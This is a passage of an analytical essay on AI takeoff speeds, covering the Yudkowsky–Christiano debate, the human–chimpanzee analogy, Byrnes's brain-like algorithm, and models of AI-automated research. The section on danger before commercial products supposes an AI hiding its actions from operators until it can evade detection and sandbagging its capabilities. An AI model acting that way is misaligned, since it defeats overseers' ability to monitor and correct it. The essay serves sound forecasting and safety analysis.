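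Some well-known researchers also think that current AI is missing something. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an "age of scaling" was giving way to an age of research, because models generalise much worse than people. LeCun founded AMI Labs because he does not expect language models to reach human-level intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI agents could not keep learning from experience.

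These opinions do not by themselves support a fast takeoff. Karpathy based his estimate on a list of separate problems he considered difficult but solvable, which suggests many advances of ordinary size. AMI Labs has not promised quick results either. Sutskever and LeCun also run companies that will be worth much less if language models prove to be enough.

Results from 2026 weaken the case that an idea is missing. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games went from almost zero to well over half in six months. The games require players to work out unfamiliar rules by playing, which is close to what sceptics said current AI systems could not do. But the leading companies publish little about their training, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gain came from extending existing methods or from something new.

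A game is also much shorter than a business. METR can reliably measure time horizons only up to 16 hours, and a working year of about 2,000 hours is seven doublings beyond even that. Seven doublings will take about two years if the horizon doubles every three and a half months, or about four years if it doubles every seven. If progress stalls well before then, Byrnes's belief will look much more plausible.

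A new idea can also be necessary for progress and still produce only a modest jump. In 2021, AI arguably needed another idea to become good at hard mathematics, which turned out to be reinforcement learning for reasoning. Yet the first reasoning model put Epoch AI's index only about eight months ahead of trend. A fast takeoff would require an idea with a far larger effect.

Christiano leaves open whether AI will need new methods, but he expects any new methods to matter gradually. In the 2021 discussions, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, said he thought the kind of AI that will transform the world had already had its equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight, and that neither event mattered much at the time.

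### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky looks for cases in which the last few ideas accounted for nearly all of the success. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He also said that no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are weaker than they look, because a market often rewards the first or largest network far more than one that is almost as good. They show that small differences in design can lead to large differences in success, but not that the winner could do much more than its predecessors.

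Yudkowsky's main example, human evolution, does concern ability. In the about seven million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor, natural selection for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans produced a brain that could also design nuclear power plants. By his account, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than a tenth of humans' impact on the environment. He infers that a small change to a mind's design can add ability in many fields at once.

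*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, adds a comparison of brain sizes. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Alexander also matches the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since 1955, so that the seven million years from chimpanzee level to human level correspond to about one year. He calls this comparison very forced, but if AI followed the same schedule, it would make that transition before the world economy could complete a four-year doubling.

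Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology. Abilities that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, because simple improvements remain unused. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs better and better products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the company sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, only because it had neglected something obvious for years.

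AI Impacts gives the same reply and concludes from it that if people aim directly at human-like abilities, they should be able to build agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that are like humans but somewhat worse. It also doubts that individual intelligence explains most of humans' success, since language lets groups pass on and combine what their members discover.

Language models fit this expectation fairly well. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussions, pointed out that AI systems were mastering a lot of mathematics and language with far less computing power than a human brain. He thought this, along with AI's decades of surpassing people in one field after another, was significant evidence that AI would develop more smoothly than humans did.

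In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky said he did not see why it mattered what evolution was selecting for, given how quickly hominids became good at science and technology. In his reply to Christiano, he argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so there must be some fairly small change that adds many abilities at once. People could find a similar change in AI, regardless of why evolution found this one late.

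The evolutionary record supports Yudkowsky's view that such changes are possible, but Christiano's reply is a reason to think they are less likely in methods that thousands of people are already trying to improve. Large improvements are more likely to remain unused in methods that few people study. Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee example should not carry much weight.

### A small project with a brain-like algorithm

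Byrnes expects the improvement to come from a method that few people study. He takes the human brain as proof that a much better learning algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run roughly the same algorithm. The instructions for building the brain have to fit into a small genome. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but no simulation based on one of them can do anything useful.

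He concludes that AI with the right algorithm would not need a separate research project for each new use. A person steering an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets much better at it within a few hours. Similarly, copies of a single AI design could learn whatever jobs they or their owners chose.

Byrnes guesses that after the discovery, one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo and others, allows millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes thinks all this is probably 5 to 25 years away.

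If Byrnes is right, a team of thirty could go from a curiosity to superintelligence within a year, before anyone had sold a product. This could happen without AI improving its own design. But cheap training makes it harder to keep a lead. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of people and groups could afford to train such a system once they knew how, and that researchers working on small models are already publishing their results. Rivals could therefore copy the method for little more than its inventors spent developing it. The first team would stay ahead only if it kept the last steps secret or if a lead of a few months were enough.

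Byrnes admits that people seldom overlook an extremely profitable breakthrough, but he gives some examples of ones they did overlook, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that a simple idea can be hard to find. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize, and many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

In the main reply, a commenter under the post accepts that a simple core might exist but denies that it would lead to superintelligence so quickly. The commenter estimates that 30 pages would be enough to explain the core of modern language models, yet developers needed many years to make them as good as they are. The first version of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient too, so a large company would make it work on an enormous cluster before anyone could run it on a gaming card. The commenter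 expects more than a year to pass between a system that automates large parts of AI research on such a cluster and a superintelligence that someone could train on a single card.

Byrnes compares his hypothetical system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a system that learns from scratch is useless for a long time, and most of the work is done by the time it reaches the level of a skilled human. The commenter answered that developers would combine the new algorithm with imitation to get useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks this would hinder learning, just as a person who automatically repeated what others said would understand less.

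The two also disagree about how much more compute it takes to go from skilled human to clearly superhuman. The commenter estimated 30 to 300 times as much, based on DeepMind's Go programs, but expected slower gains for AI systems that match top human experts, which would imply about 40,000 times as much for the same improvement. The table shows what these factors mean if a developer has to wait for its compute to grow fourfold a year, and if a single gaming card is enough at the start.

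| Extra compute needed | Wait at fourfold growth a year | Equivalent number of gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 2.5 years | 30 |
| 300-fold | 4.1 years | 300 |
| 40,000-fold | 7.6 years | 40,000 |

A university could afford 300 cards, and large AI companies already own more than the equivalent of 40,000. The dispute therefore depends less on how steeply performance rises with compute than on how much hardware the method needs when it first works. If it needs one card, the hardware to scale it up already exists and there is no wait, but if it first works on the world's largest cluster, its developer will have to wait years for more hardware.

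Evolution may hint at whether a weak version would be useful. Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to help, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts. But if people copy those parts in a different order, a partial copy may not be useful. Engineers who rebuild a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that runs until they add the last piece, even though the first inventors had worse engines that worked at every stage.

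### Rivals and thresholds

Christiano's argument about early investment is the main objection to the claim that one project could outrun all the others. He said that an important application of AI would count against his argument if it came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. Even one such case close to transformative AI would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would have been really surprised if EfficientZero, the Atari program, had turned out to be crucial for robotics, because much larger teams in laboratories with over $100 million in funding were working on that problem.

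AI Impacts gives an economic reason why even a sharp threshold need not produce a sudden gain. Suppose guns currently fire bullets at 100 metres per second and would become a hundred times as useful just above 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to cross the threshold. If they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but value for money hardly changes, because the better gun costs so much more. The argument assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. If nobody expects a new algorithm to be so valuable, someone could discover it without spending much.

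AI Impacts is also unconvinced that a simple algorithm for intelligence would cause a jump, because people have invented many simple things and large discontinuities are still rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause discontinuities often. It also does not think that the ease of copying software creates jumps, though copying can increase the effect of a jump that has already happened. When a developer releases a better audio player, millions of copies can spread quickly, but each replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

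Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks the word "discontinuity" misrepresents his position. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he says the main disagreement is whether early AGI will improve mostly because existing systems progress along their curves or because new systems start on steeper ones. He expects that a new system will sometimes surpass all human knowledge within an afternoon, soon after it starts working. He points out that DeepMind made AlphaZero by taking AlphaGo's design apart and rebuilding it, not just by training AlphaGo more.

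If a new system can do that in an afternoon, then early investment by rivals makes little difference. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are simple and a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for results from the outside world. Much of human knowledge comes from experiments that take time, so we can infer little from AlphaZero about how quickly a system could learn medicine or engineering.

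Competition also works less well if investors cannot judge an idea. A commenter in the 2021 discussions pointed out that a researcher may have good reasons for pursuing an unusual approach but find them hard to explain to anyone without the same experience. A society could spend as much as possible on AI and still have many such researchers working on different approaches, each with little outside support.

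### What past trends can say about undiscovered algorithms

Some of Christiano's critics object to using economic history at all. Bensinger said that whether some algorithm could match people at scientific reasoning without much compute is a fact about the physical world. He saw no reason why the history of bridges and steamships would be different in a world where such an algorithm exists. A commenter in the 2021 thread imagined a universe in which the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could destroy the world. That universe's economy might have developed much like ours, so it would be strange to argue that the collider is safe because it costs only a small fraction of world output.

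Shulman answered that the historical record is evidence about the ideas people have already explored, including those in computer science. It suggests that gains are spread across enough ideas that progress isn't very uneven when thousands or millions of people are contributing. Cotra made a related point about the AI Impacts survey. She thought it measured how often a single innovation makes a big difference when many people are already trying hard to improve something. Bridges are relevant because people try hard to improve them, even though they have little else in common with AI.

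The critics are right that economic trends cannot show whether a powerful algorithm exists. But a fast takeoff also requires somebody to find it suddenly, without much weaker versions coming first. Past searches provide a starting probability that this will happen, and evidence about AI itself can then change it. Shah, for instance, started from about 5%. Evidence five times as likely if AI is an exception as if it is not should raise his probability to 21%, and evidence nineteen times as likely would raise it to 50%.

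The human brain exists whether AI progress will be sudden or gradual, so its existence alone should not change the probability of either much. Byrnes's stronger evidence is the apparent simplicity of the cortex, because a simple algorithm is easier to complete quickly. His critics doubt that the cortex is simple. The commenter who defended early, inefficient versions thought the brain seemed much more complex than a language model.

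A weaker conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. A new idea might start a period of faster progress, as deep learning did, but lead to transformative AI only after much more investment. Takeoff could then be slow but begin earlier than today's trends suggest. The commenter who made this argument did not expect such an advance in any particular year, but would not have been very surprised by one within a decade. Progress could therefore be predictable from year to year and still differ greatly from a ten-year forecast.

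### Danger before commercial products

Even a strong system that nobody else can match might not affect the economy quickly, because companies still have to turn it into products. The commenter who proposed the maturity scale gave a further reason to think that a dangerous system could skip much of this work. Part of making a profitable product is getting the AI system to pursue its users' goals, and a system that pursues other goals could have large effects before anyone has solved that problem. The commenter also said that the first superintelligent system might run extremely slowly and need a lot of work to speed it up, which would delay its effects.

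Yudkowsky noted that governments could already raise output a great deal by opening borders and loosening restrictions on housing construction, and that AI systems that build houses would face the same restrictions. Researchers do not need permission to build a prototype, so he expects the most advanced systems to be far ahead of anything on sale.

Alexander thinks an AI system's behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities improve steadily. Suppose a system wants to do something its operators would forbid. If it can hide only 95% of what it does, it will probably not try, because its operators would catch it. Once it is confident that it can hide everything, it can act. He adds that such a system might pretend to be less capable than it is, which would make measured performance misleading too.

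Christiano responded to the general worry by limiting his claim to the performance of AI systems, which he predicted would grow "relatively continuously and predictably". He said this did not mean that AI was safe or even that risk would emerge gradually. Another commenter with a similar view argued that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to produce billions of dollars of value. Such a system would be harder to overlook, but only if somebody tested or used it before it caused harm.

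Gradual progress would still give developers more chances to notice a problem. If they repeatedly test their systems for deception, they should find some that try to deceive them badly before they build one that does it well. Testing helps less if abilities improve so fast that a system passes through the detectable stage between two tests.

### Christiano's probabilities

Christiano is less confident in a slow takeoff than his role in the debate suggests. In the 2021 thread he gave about a 30% probability to a fast takeoff by his own test, and maybe 10–20% to the kind of world Yudkowsky imagines. He gave similar probabilities to other outcomes that seemed strange to him, such as AI never causing an economic explosion. If Yudkowsky's kind of world counts as part of the 30%, it makes up between a third and two-thirds of it, and the rest is fast takeoffs that happen in some other way.

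He had also described his threshold for fast takeoff as strict enough to break any plausible historical precedent. When someone pointed out the two precedents that AI Impacts had found in estimates of early world output, he agreed that he had been wrong. He changed his description to a threshold "intended to be faster than historical precedent" but probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He remained sceptical of the early figures and suspected that later revisions would make those accelerations look milder.

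Later reports of Christiano's opinion give a fast takeoff a similar or higher probability. Alexander put Christiano's probability at about one-third in 2022. In a later LessWrong discussion, a participant recalled Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI arrived within ten years, and invited him to correct this if it was wrong. If the report is accurate, evidence that AGI is near should also raise his probability of a fast takeoff.

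At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 69% chance of a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, almost exactly his own figure. The estimate had fallen by about four percentage points after the debate. An informal survey used a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky), and the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Alexander had said that such a result should move people a little towards Yudkowsky, and a small shift seems right. The result shows that AI's mathematical ability improved faster than Christiano expected, but two of the leading companies reached the standard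 at the same time, which does not look like one project getting ahead of the rest.

### A fast takeoff without a jump

The absence of jumps doesn't imply a slow takeoff either. If AI output grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, takeoff is fast even if no idea, system or score ever jumps. Smooth growth rules out a gap between one system and the next, but it doesn't limit how much can happen in a year.

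Short timelines have the same effect. Suppose that in 2030 AI becomes good enough to double world output within a year. For takeoff to be slow, output must also double between 2026 and 2030. If the economy grows by 3% in the first of those years, it has to grow by about 25% in each of the other three. If it grows by 3% in each of the first two, it has to grow by about 37% in each of the other two. Companies take years to adopt new systems, so AI could improve steadily and still reach this point before the economy has had time to respond.

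Some people in the debate now expect this combination. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant found the smoothness of AI progress so far mildly surprising, but would still bet at two-to-one odds that the central predictions in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* will prove false.

Steady progress can also have abrupt consequences if the important abilities lie close together on the scale. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, researchers publish a minor paper about an improved benchmark score, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate of progress, it passes nearly everyone and transforms society. Gwern similarly pointed out that forecasters could not tell from language models' smooth improvement at predicting text which new abilities would appear, or when.

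AI that helps develop better AI could produce the same pattern. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if the growth rate rose far enough and quickly enough, people living through it would struggle to tell it from a discontinuity.

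## What changes when AI systems do the research

When AI systems do part of the research, an idea that improves AI also improves some of the researchers looking for the next idea. This feedback could make a discovery's total effect much larger than its initial gain, and could also change how often discoveries happen.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training compute. They argue that feedback does not have to produce it, because progress can slow down even after AI has taken over all the research if each improvement is harder to find than the last. I. J. Good, by contrast, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion.

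### How the feedback works

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a better method halves the training compute needed for a given capability. How fast developers find improvements depends on how many people work on them, on A, and on the capability, C, of the AI systems that help. C in turn depends on A and on training compute.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The total elasticity of new improvements with respect to A, written E here, is the sum of two effects:

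E = (direct effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on new improvements).

The direct effect is how earlier discoveries affect later ones without help from AI. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The second part is the feedback through AI. It is the product of two elasticities, because efficiency raises capability, which in turn speeds up new improvements. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up new improvements by 0.6%. E is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, the 0.6 rises to 1.2 and E rises to 1.1.

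Progress accelerates by itself only if E is above 1. At exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. Below 1, doubling efficiency less than doubles the yearly gains, so each year's gain is a smaller fraction of existing efficiency and the growth rate falls.

### What a sudden idea does

Suppose E is constant and all other inputs are fixed. Efficiency, A, then increases by kA^E a year, where k is a constant, so its growth rate is kA^E ÷ A = kA^(E−1). An idea that suddenly multiplies A by J therefore multiplies the growth rate by J^(E−1). A tenfold gain reduces the growth rate to 0.63 times its former value if E is 0.8, and raises it to 1.58 times that value if E is 1.2.

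The table shows how the effect of an idea that raises efficiency tenfold changes over time if efficiency is tripling every year when the idea arrives. Each figure is efficiency with the idea divided by efficiency without it.

| Years after the idea | E = 0.8 | E = 1 | E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 215 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 10 | – |
| 10 | 2.3 | 10 | – |

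The last column stops because the formula gives infinite efficiency after 2.9 years, compared with 4.6 years without the idea. Something would limit growth before then, so these figures show only that the idea speeds up growth, not by how much.

In all three cases, the idea moves developers forward along the path they were already on. It saves them 2.7 years if E is 0.8 and 1.7 years if E is 1.2. A fixed lead in years gives a shrinking advantage when growth is slowing and a growing one when it is speeding up. The initial size of a discovery's effect therefore doesn't show whether the effect will fade or compound, because that depends on the feedback.

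An idea can also change E itself. A new method that let AI systems judge which experiments are worth running would make capability more useful for research, even if it saved no training compute. Such an idea might barely affect a benchmark at first but still turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

E can also fall again. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold. Even if that process needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least with new architectures. If so, AI will speed up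 small improvements before it speeds up discoveries like the Transformer.

Acceleration could also stay confined to a narrow set of abilities. The feedback needs only abilities that help improve algorithms, while economic output depends on many others. Progress in efficiency could then accelerate for years without producing a fast takeoff.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current strength of the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index as their measure of capability. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so each doubling of effort has brought one doubling of efficiency. Gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15% more efficiency, so the feedback sustains itself if that point raises research productivity by at least about 15%.

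Their rough estimate is 9% per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have to be about twelvefold to reach the threshold.

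Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2–4% per point. METR (2026) reviewed another survey of Anthropic's staff, in a risk report from February, and considered it little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Gains in engineers' productivity also overstate the gain in research, because research needs more than labour.

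But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If each of the first eight points raised productivity by only 2%, each of the last eight must have raised it by about 17% for the total to reach fourfold. The feedback would then already be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out in the near future.

The threshold is just as uncertain because it depends on how quickly efficiency has been growing. The table repeats their calculation with the other estimates they list, still assuming research effort triples every year.

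| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5-fold | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), used in the calibration | 3-fold | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025), all stages of development | 3.5-fold | 13% |
| Ho (2026), all stages of development | 10-fold | 7% |

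With the last estimate, even an average of 9% is enough. Research effort has probably grown faster than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, and much stronger evidence that nobody has measured the feedback well.

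It is also unclear how much a gain in productivity speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed, or roughly a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a gain of about fivefold would be enough, if that means people do all their work five times as fast. METR's investigation inside Anthropic found that progress there had roughly doubled in pace, which fits the lower figure better. By Globaia's account, METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or three times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up. Unless staff had become many times more productive within months, the pace doubled with much less than a fortyfold gain.

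A doubled pace does not show that E is above 1. AI could double the pace once and then add nothing more, and Anthropic's staff and compute also changed over the same period.

### Cheaper AI researchers or more capable ones

Treating AI's contribution as a single quantity hides another possible limit. In many growth models, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on them per unit of compute.

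The tasks in his model depend on each other, so the ones only people can do hold back the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research can never exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is human labour and σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, research can reach at most 5.9 times what people could do alone if AI can do half the tasks, however many AI researchers there are. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

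When AI does research, the effect of a sudden idea that makes it cheaper to run depends on how many of the research tasks it can do. Suppose AI already supplies ten times as much labour as people do, and a new idea makes it ten times cheaper to run. If AI can do half the tasks, Tadepalli's formula for total research rises only from 4.3 to 5.5 times the human-only level. If it can do 90% of them, research rises from 11 to 68 times that level. An idea that extends AI to new tasks is limited instead by the supply of chips, because the same chips then have to cover more work.

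In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates by itself only if efficiency and capability both improve quickly enough, meaning that the return he calculates for each exceeds 1. The return for efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. Assuming that research tasks vary in length roughly as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

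The return is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in published estimates. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the combinations, and in another 37%, only the capability return did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support one. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

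Tadepalli's result looks more favourable to acceleration than that of Cunningham and colleagues. However, they estimate whether AI adds enough to research now, while he estimates what would eventually happen if recent relationships continued and AI took over an ever larger share of the work. Both could be right if the feedback is currently too weak but getting stronger.

### Compute that AI labour cannot replace

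Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, although he considers it one of the biggest potential obstacles. If an AI system proposes a thousand changes to a model, somebody still has to train models to find out which changes work. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs.

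How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace some of the experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated this with two models. In the baseline, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so researchers with too few chips can compensate by thinking more carefully. The second model accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models. Its elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so research needs labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions, and ten times as many AI researchers with the same chips would discover hardly anything more. The data on wages and research compute are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

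Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI has fully automated research. According to Tadepalli, their 2025 report puts the return to software research at between 1 and 4, which favours acceleration. But the return measures only how much efficiency improves when research effort doubles, and Whitfill and Wu's second model casts doubt on whether a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can keep doubling its effort.

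An incident at OpenAI suggests that its researchers could use more chips than they have. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, though this doesn't show how valuable the replacement experiments were.

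A new idea could relieve a shortage of compute for experiments. If it cuts the compute needed for a given result tenfold, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of that kind. But if researchers can learn the important things only from models as large as the newest ones, they may use the savings to run larger experiments rather than more of them. This is more likely if the benefit of the best ideas depends on scale, as the Transformer's seems to have.

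More capable AI can also earn money to pay for more chips, which adds a second, slower feedback loop. With this loop included, progress could keep accelerating even if better algorithms alone were not enough. But the loop depends on factories, power supplies and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition ended in the first three months of 2026.

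### Who has the ideas

The most detailed figures on AI's share of the work come from AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index based on internal records, including Slack messages. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

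At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's count, the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. None was at level 5, where AI would also identify the problem.

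The 26% is therefore probably mostly work that people chose and AI carried out. Proposing ideas could be one of the tasks that AI leads, but Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, show a similar pattern. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They also still set priorities and chose which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, but the amount of text is a poor measure of ideas, since one sentence can contain a more important idea than a thousand lines of code.

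Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published results from the original code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Both results matter for automated research, but finding a new direction is harder than choosing well between options or repeating finished work.

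Tests of AI systems' original ideas are fewer, and their results are less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, with more than 100 language researchers, in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. A high rating means that an idea sounds promising, but it doesn't show that the idea works. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing what to do and doing it.

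One of METR's experiments measured results instead. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly, and each 1% gain in speed cost an estimated $2,500 or so. The agents' result comes from a single run, so another might differ. Still, it is what one would expect if AI systems quickly use up the obvious improvements and rarely find a new kind.

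METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this. According to Globaia, METR concluded that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping people, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers did describe "signs of life". CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures, so an AI system could have an important idea long before outsiders learn of it.

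### More researchers and less time between ideas

Adding millions of AI researchers should make progress smoother in one sense and more abrupt in another. The table uses the earlier example of a field where ordinary improvements triple efficiency every year and, once a decade, a single idea raises it a hundredfold. It shows what happens if AI doubles the pace of all discoveries, or only of the small ones.

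| | Time between large ideas | Years of ordinary progress in each large idea | Large ideas' share of logarithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI researchers | 10 years | 4.2 | 30% |
| AI doubles the pace of all discoveries | 5 years | 2.1 | 30% |
| AI doubles the pace of small discoveries only | 10 years | 2.1 | 17% |

When AI systems speed up research, each large idea is worth fewer years of ordinary progress, as with any increase in effort. But a hundredfold gain is just as large when it arrives, and governments and companies may not respond any faster. If AI doubles the pace of all discoveries, they have half as long to adapt before the next one. If E is also above 1, each large idea shortens that time further.

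The evidence so far is closer to the last row, since AI seems to help mostly with coding, running experiments and small optimisations. Extra AI researchers may also duplicate each other's work. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, ten times as much effort would make progress 3.2 times as fast. Copies of one model may duplicate even more work than people do, because they have the same training and are likely to try the same things first.

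AI could make progress more abrupt even if it never has a large idea, by shortening the time between someone else's idea and a strong working version. Much of that time has gone into programming, debugging and small improvements, which is the work AI now does best. This work has also helped task performance improve more smoothly than the ideas behind it. If agents can do in weeks what took the developers of earlier methods years, sudden advances in ideas will lead to more sudden gains in performance, and the premise that a strong version comes quickly and cheaply will be more plausible. Developers will still have to wait for chips if an idea needs a training run as large as GPT-3's was for its time.
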